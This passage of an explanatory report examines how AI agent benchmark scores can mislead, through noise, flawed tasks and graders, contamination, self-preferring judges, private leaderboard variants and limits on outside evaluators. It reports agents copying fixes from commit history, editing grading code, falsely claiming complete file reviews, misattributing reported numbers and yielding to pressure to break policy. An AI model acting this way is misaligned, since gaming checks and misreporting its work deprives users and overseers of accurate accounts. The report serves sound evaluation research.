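| 500 | −2 to +10 | +0.5 to +7.5 |

With 500 tasks, only the paired comparison shows that the rival is ahead. Readers cannot calculate this comparison from two published percentages, so developers need to release the result for each task.

Readers can also use those results to see whether a lead depends on a few tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on one task within it. Nobody had repeated the run, so it was impossible to tell whether the lead would recur.

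Testing many variants also produces false leads. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a scaffold, and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, close to the lowest figure Bjarnason and colleagues found. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 2.8 points above its true level. If the developer publishes only that score, the usual margin of error will be misleading because it doesn't account for the selection. The developer should disclose the number of variants and retest the winner, preferably on new tasks.

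A leaderboard of six models involves 15 pairwise comparisons. If all six models were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of 0.75 false differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six models on 1,497 questions. The claims about how the models ranked held up only in an analysis that paired the scores and corrected for the number of comparisons.

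### Cost and time beside the score

Even when an agent's lead is measured precisely, it may not be worth the extra cost. Suppose one agent solves 80% of tasks at $2 per attempt and another solves 84% at $6. The first costs $2.50 per solved task and the second costs $7.14. Over 100 tasks, the second agent costs $400 more and solves four more tasks, so each extra success costs $100. Whether that is a good price depends on the task, and it may be reasonable for repairing a security hole but far too high for tidying a spreadsheet.

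A buyer who knows the average cost may still be surprised by the bill. Rabanser and colleagues found that token use varied greatly between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, and that Gemini and many Claude models took more actions on hard tasks. A report should therefore give the median cost and a high percentile, and include the cost of failed attempts.

Median and 90th-percentile usage can be far apart. According to OpenAI's November figures for its own researchers, reported by EconoTimes, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. These totals don't give the cost of a completed task, because researchers often run several agents at once and their usage includes failed work.

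Reports should also distinguish elapsed time from total agent time. When METR tested agents on seven AI research tasks, it varied the time limit and the number of runs, and reported score@k, the best score from *k* runs. Four two-hour runs use eight hours of agent time but can finish in two hours if they run in parallel. A customer with a deadline needs to know the elapsed time, while total agent time determines most of the bill.

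## Checking the tasks, the scoring and the transcripts

A registered plan, a fair baseline and a margin of error don't make a result reliable if the benchmark is faulty. If some tasks are impossible or the grader accepts wrong answers, more runs will make the score more precise but won't correct the error.

### Two questions about a benchmark

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 checks for people who build or use agent benchmarks. Most of the checks concern two conditions. A benchmark has **task validity** when an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has **outcome validity** when an agent gets a passing score if and only if it solved the task.

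Each condition can fail in two ways. An agent without the ability may find a shortcut, or an agent with the ability may face an impossible task. The grader may pass a wrong solution or fail a correct one. Shortcuts and false passes raise the score, while impossible tasks and false failures lower it.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven lacked task validity and seven lacked outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and the developers of eight had not acknowledged weaknesses in their design or implementation.

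| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline service) | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | Such an agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (coding) | The agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | A cheating agent can score 100% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
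| WebArena (websites) | The grader accepts irrelevant or empty answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The τ-bench error arises in tasks where a simulated customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader reasonably checks that the database is unchanged at the end, but an agent that sends only empty replies also passes this check. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, less than the agent that did nothing. A reader cannot tell from those two scores whether the GPT-4o agent completed a single booking correctly. Running a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing, so developers can publish its score as a baseline.

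A grader can also make simple mistakes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) describes a WebArena task that asked an agent how long a route would take. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the grader, which relied partly on a language model, accepted "45 + 8 minutes".

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are worst cases and do not show how much real agents gained. The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, and a benchmark can fail a check because of a minor flaw. But the checklist helped with repairs. In CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, the grader counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database never executed it. This error had inflated the agents' performance by 32.5%.

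Passing both checks still doesn't establish that the tasks represent the skill named in the claim. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, calls this broader property construct validity and warns that weak links between tasks and the ability they are meant to measure lead to poorly supported claims.

### SWE-bench Verified

The history of SWE-bench shows that flaws can survive a careful review. The 2023 benchmark graded agents with the tests that came with the original fixes, and some of those tests rejected correct work. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*.

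By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

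In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail of the original fix that the agent could not have known. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single bug, but the tests cover three because the original developers had fixed all three at once. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

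The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, and a faulty test is a common reason for repeated failure. It found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

This selection also favoured flaws that lower scores. If a test is too lenient, agents pass it, so the task is unlikely to appear in a list of failures. Zhu and colleagues cite separate work that looked for lenient tests and found that agents could pass 5.2% of Verified tasks without a correct fix. Adding stricter tests changed the leaderboard rank of 24% of agents.

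OpenAI's second concern was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers. The SWE-bench projects and their fixes are public, and many developers train models on such code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out more details. Each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash returned the exact fix when given only a task's ID.

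GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The post gives examples but no overall rate. It is good evidence that contamination exists but does not show how many points contamination adds to a score.

Contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know this too, so this doesn't prove that the model had memorised the task. But a more capable model without that knowledge could write a correct fix and still fail.

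### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's harder SWE-Bench Pro, where its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Some of that rise may come from better scaffolds. Scale Labs got the 23.3% by running GPT-5 in the SWE-Agent scaffold. In CAIS's scaffold comparison, GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in Codex than in the common scaffold.

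In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation after five months.

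The estimate has some support because two methods gave similar results, but both started from the same filter and neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark, and outsiders cannot check its verdicts on individual tasks because it did not publish them.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but only 531 remain once the 200 that the first review classed as broken are removed, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. According to the same review, about 30 tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested work. In at least 26 of the other broken tasks it passed, the model met requirements that were missing, misleading or needlessly specific. It may have guessed well, remembered the original fix or found a copy of it.

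| Flaw | Effect on the score | Evidence from SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated detail | Lowers it | 35.5% of the 138 audited Verified tasks |
| Tests cover work the description omits | Lowers it | 18.8% of the same 138 |
| The description contradicts the tests | Lowers it | A Pro task asked for one space and its test expected two, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports |
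| Tests miss part of the work | Raises it | 4.1% of Pro tasks according to the agents, 9.4% according to the engineers |
| The model saw the fix in training | Raises it | Examples from all three models tested |
| The agent can find the fix during the run | Raises it | Transcripts of agents searching the project's history |

These errors affect models differently, so they do not simply cancel out. Overly strict tests lower the score of a model that solves the problem in its own way, and contamination raises the score of a model that has seen the original solution. A benchmark could therefore give a plausible average score and still rank the models in the wrong order.

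### What transcripts reveal

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index a month before OpenAI's audit. According to The Decoder, the company had found that some models copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of every change to the code. Copied code passes the tests just as original code does, so readers can't detect the copying from the score, but they can see in a transcript that the agent opened the history.

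CAIS published transcripts in which agents looked for fixes in a project's history or online. It then replaced each project's history with a single entry and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions for the older benchmark, with no network access and no history from after the bug report. Two scores on the same benchmark are not comparable if only one tester took these precautions.

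Some models look for the answer more often than others. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference talk, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the fix from the history in 25% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 18%, Gemini models in about 1% and GPT models in none. The summary omits the exact number of runs and how many attempts succeeded. These differences may have affected rankings. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored only 31 points on the version of SWE-Bench Pro that Artificial Analysis used, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. After Artificial Analysis replaced that test with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Overly strict tests could also have contributed to the low score.

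*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases from published transcripts and evaluation reports in which scores overstated or understated what agents could do. Some agents in hacking tests found the answers in blog posts, and others edited the grading code so that it reported success. Environment failures lowered scores. Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and a scoring bug in one benchmark led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

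Transcripts also show harm that a pass or fail mark doesn't record. Some customer service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. A coding agent that makes a typing error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both fail, but a customer would see them very differently.

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. A language model then compared each transcript with the official answer and judged whether the agent deserved a pass. The researchers also checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

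Without those tasks, the average pass^5 score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the 25 flawed tasks, so almost all of the increase came from removing tasks that agents hardly ever passed consistently. Because Kirgis and colleagues searched among failures, they were less likely to find tasks that agents passed undeservedly, as in OpenAI's first audit. But another team had independently found many of the same errors. Zhu and colleagues had also shown that an agent could pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing, so the benchmark's flaws could raise scores as well as lower them.

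In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, and both models are now old. The difference would still matter to an airline, because real customers will also argue with the agent.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that designing better tests isn't enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially on long tasks. An agent that passes a test by copying a bug's official fix from the project's history has shown little about how it would handle a customer's unsolved bug, which has no official fix to copy. Some might say the agent still deserves its pass because only results matter, but that would be fair only if the benchmark were the real job.

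A run can fill a million tokens, so testers usually have to use a language model to read the transcripts. The most serious objection is that this model can misjudge a transcript just as it can misjudge an answer, and may favour models from its own family. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting one specific behaviour is much easier than completing the task. They recommend checking the model's labels against human judgements on transcripts that the testers did not use to write its instructions. They also advise counting the behaviour separately in passed and failed runs, because cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs does little to raise the score.

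Some testers already do much of this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a Claude-based agent reads the full transcript of every passing run on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks. A run scores zero if the tested agent obtained the answer from outside or tampered with the grading. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its pass. Artificial Analysis reports the share of runs that lost a pass this way and how often safety refusals blocked a run. The refusal rate is an upper limit on how much refusals could have lowered a model's score. Because the review covers only passing runs, it cannot reveal broken tasks that caused capable agents to fail.

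### An audit trail with every score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under it, anyone publishing a score would also state how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's builders did to limit answer leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

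Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for announcing both audits without releasing its labels for individual tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a model with an overall score of 80.3% could have solved anywhere from 73% to 100% of the 531 tasks not labelled broken, depending on how many of the 200 broken ones it passed. With the labels and the model's result on each task, anyone could calculate its score on those 531 without rerunning it. Goldacre's team could count switched outcomes in drug trials because it had public registry entries to compare with the articles, and outsiders need similar records to check benchmark scores.

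Brief warnings are a poor substitute for such records. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI put an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro score and wrote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Readers could tell that the score might be too high, but not by how much.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. In the GPT-5.5 post, OpenAI also reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or vetting, and gave no scores for other companies' models.

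Benchmark builders have a good reason to keep tasks secret, since published tasks and answers can end up in training data. Publishing transcripts carries the same risk because a transcript usually contains the task and often a working solution. OpenAI advises builders who do publish to password-protect the files and include canary strings, unique markers that let developers filter the files out of training data. These precautions depend on developers' cooperation and do not stop an agent from finding the answers online during a test.

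But keeping tasks private also makes mistakes in them harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because its public tasks were available to read. If a private benchmark has as many broken tasks, only its owner can find them. Newly written tasks reduce the risk of contamination but do not guarantee good grading. Datacurve, which built DeepSWE, commissioned or wrote the benchmark's tasks from scratch. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's hand-written graders check what the code does rather than how the agent wrote it. That design addresses the main faults in SWE-bench, but each grader still needs checking.

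A benchmark's owner can publish most of Ganhotra's audit trail while keeping the tasks secret, including the number of tasks reviewed and removed, how often reviewers disagreed, the leakage checks and the score on the cleaner subset. The tasks in public benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro are already online, so secrecy is no reason to withhold the labels. The unstated requirements of private tests are harder to disclose because describing them could give away the answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive material and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the transcripts. The owner could give these evaluators the tasks and tests on the same terms, and publish the material after retiring the benchmark.

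Cost is a smaller obstacle to checking tasks than it used to be, because agents can do some of the reviewing. Having five engineers review each of 286 tasks takes 1,430 reviews, which few academic teams could afford. OpenAI's agents were more conservative than the engineers, but the two reviews overlapped on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. A benchmark's owner could therefore have agents check every task and pay people to review the flagged tasks plus a random sample of the others. The random sample would show how many flaws the agents had missed, which neither of OpenAI's audits measured.

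## Establishing who checked the result and how independent they were

Few readers can run the tests and read the transcripts themselves, so their trust in a result depends on who did. A validator with no ties to the developer has less to gain from a good score, but it usually sees less of the evidence. By one count, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a published score from only one party, so readers rarely have a second result to compare.

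### The agent's own report

An agent usually ends a run with a message about what it did. A user who accepts that message without checking is relying on the agent to validate its own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate these messages are. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Every task was feasible, because the tools worked and each model could process all the files at once. Software then used the transcripts to identify which files each agent had opened. It counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else in the scenario.

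Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Together, these misleading reports occurred in 80% of incomplete runs and 55% of all runs. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid than less capable ones.

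Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users knew that more checking was needed. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents improved coverage but did not make the agents more candid. Under that requirement, 83% to 100% of each model's incomplete reviews were misleading.

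These rates do not apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly against Claude Opus. They also used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the final reports, including those from other Claude models. Software calculated the coverage figures from the transcripts, so those figures do not depend on its classifications.

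An agent's report can also be wrong when its numbers are real. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that AI agents had written for a benchmark of open research problems. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results, and the rest were settings or extraction errors. For 53 of the 211 results, the agent's files did not support the number as the paper described it. Six of the 53 had no plausible source in the files, and the other 47 came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, they estimated that such misattributions made up 81% of the unsupported numbers.

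In one paper, the agent reported the result of a single run as the average of three. In another, it reported 1.57 as a measure of a quantum circuit's overhead, but the matching 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds. Searching an agent's files for a reported number will not catch such errors. In this study, that kind of search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, so a reader needs to know which run produced the number.

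The sample deliberately included extra numbers that software had already traced to a source, so the 53 unsupported numbers out of 211 are not an error rate. The study also covers only one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. Still, the two studies together give good reason to check an agent's account of its work against the transcript.

### A grader from the same model family

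Developers often use one model to grade another, as OpenAI did on HealthBench Professional. A grading model may favour its own text or text from models in the same family, a bias called self-preference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text more accurately, the models' preference for it also grew. However, a model that prefers its own answer is not biased if that answer is better. The clearest sign of bias is a grader favouring its own answer when an independent check shows that answer to be wrong.

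Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested for self-preference in a harder setting, where the grader had to inspect an agent's files and decide whether its paper described the work honestly. GPT-6 Astra was the benchmark's official judge, and they had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria.

| Agents that wrote the papers | Criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
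|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers and Astra passed 6. The gap between their pass rates, in percentage points, was largest for Anthropic's agents, which looks like self-preference. But the gap was largest for OpenAI's agents when measured as a proportion of the failures Astra recorded. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the two judges ran in different software, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out self-preference.

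Two results are better evidence that Astra's favourable assessment of OpenAI's agents was not simply bias. Claude ranked the three groups in the same order. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a checker that uses no language model and tries to trace each number in a paper to a result file. On average, it confirmed 76% and 63% of the numbers in papers by the two OpenAI agents, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven. The checker fails to confirm many correct numbers, so these percentages are useful for comparing agents but understate their accuracy.

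Changing the judge preserved the ranking but doubled the pass rate. A claim such as "our agent passes 40% of integrity audits" therefore means little unless the developer names the judge. When the judge and one of the agents come from the same company, the developer can have another company's model and some human experts grade a sample, then publish how often the judges disagreed.

### The developer's staff

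Employees have the most complete evidence, but their employer benefits from a favourable account of it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

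METR, the evaluator that ran the developer-productivity trials, had read the private version of the report. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but it would have fit a speed-up of 1.2 as well as 1.97. Nobody outside the company could have told the two apart without seeing the private report.

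### A benchmark the developer paid for

Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had exceeded 2%. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, and it had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

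Epoch replied that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and conceded that it should have negotiated harder for openness. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding the solutions to about 50 of them as a check.

The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the public model differed from the announced one, OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold in its own test, and Epoch had changed the problem set since the announcement.

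Benchmarks like this are expensive, and sometimes only a developer is willing to pay for one. But when the score comes out, readers need to know about the funding and about the developer's access to the problems and solutions. An outsider cannot check a verbal promise. Withholding some of the solutions is more useful than a promise, because a model that had memorised the other answers should do noticeably worse on the problems whose solutions were withheld. With only 50 problems, though, the comparison would miss a small advantage.

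### A leaderboard with private trial runs

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The Arena mostly tests chatbots, but allowing private entries weakens any agent leaderboard in the same way.

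Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had privately tested many model variants on the Arena and published a score for only one. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs.

The highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one, as with variants of a scaffold. Here the luck comes from who voted and what they asked. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

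LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but choosing the highest-scoring copy turns this noise into an inflated score. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of about 21 points, the best would on average score about 21 points too high. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as people vote on the released model. The two figures are compatible because more votes mean less noise.

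LMArena's criticism of the paper's simulation is more damaging. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. According to LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LMArena also argues that if one variant really is better, helping a developer find it is part of a benchmark's purpose.

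That defence works only if the developer releases the variant it tested. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena in April 2025, puzzling users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta had submitted a version customised "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to TechCrunch.

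Private testing also gives developers access to the prompts that voters use. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding Arena data to a model's training mix raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model. The experiment is evidence that developers can train for this style of question, but it does not measure the gain on the Arena itself.

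LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit variants if there is capacity, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. LMArena also helped Cohere, which employs many of the paper's authors, test nine variants. Singh and colleagues disclose that some of them had entered models on the leaderboard they were criticising, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

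LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. This addresses lucky scores, but not Willison's objection that readers never see the scores of the rejected variants. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Even publishing only the number of variants tested would help, because readers could then estimate how much luck might have raised the selected model's score.

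### Outside evaluators and their terms

A developer can hire or invite an outside evaluator and still control what the public learns. For example, when METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

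That is somewhat reassuring, but readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic had vetoed. Reviews published under such terms may be too favourable as a group, even if each one is honest, just as drug trials may be when investigators need the sponsor's permission to publish.

An evaluator's access also limits what they can find. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Such testing also tells evaluators little about the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

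Two developers have since let evaluators work inside their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors in a pilot. Each assessor has its own agreement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one in detail.

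| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its first assessment; Anthropic supplied equipment, workspace and free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic grants employee-like access and can withdraw it | The agreement lists models and documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more and approves the staff |
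| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic may redact non-public information but cannot veto a report | OpenAI may request redactions and delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

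Some details of METR's arrangement come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

The first major product of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, studying internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

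METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

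Anthropic thus cut nothing when it held a veto, but it cut most of the key evidence from the November report, when it had no veto. The most likely reason is that the November report dealt with commercially valuable information about research speed. METR disclosed the redactions and included a table of what it could and could not discuss, which is far better than cutting evidence without telling readers. But it also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. That is the kind of evidence other experts would most want to see themselves, and for now they have to rely on METR's judgement.

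OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil the pledge.

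The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction because Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluators concerns models that the public cannot yet use. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will still receive Transluce's full findings, including any that Transluce cannot publish. The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying training, testing and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits on its work.

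An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to the company it evaluates. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would often have to decline an audit.

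These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they do not show that METR has softened a finding, and its statement about the redactions was awkward for Anthropic. A more persistent problem is that evaluators value access, so the fear of losing it could influence a report even when the developer does not pay them. Using several evaluators with separate agreements would reduce that risk, as would preventing developers from ending access in response to criticism. A few laws will soon require outside audits, which could provide that protection.

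### Assurance levels

"Independently evaluated" can describe a week of testing or years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and still rely partly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, examine the organisation as well as its models, and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels are meant to make serious deception progressively harder, and AAL-4 involves continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to mislead the auditors.

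Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the higher levels out of reach with current methods. Their proposal predates the embedded teams, but by these definitions METR's work at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1, while Transluce's six-week pilot is closer to it. Neither team could be confident of detecting falsified internal company records.

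An assurance level describes how deeply the auditors looked, not what they found. A developer could truthfully advertise an "AAL-2 audit" that had found serious faults, so any report of the level has to include the auditors' conclusion.

### Sponsorship in medical research

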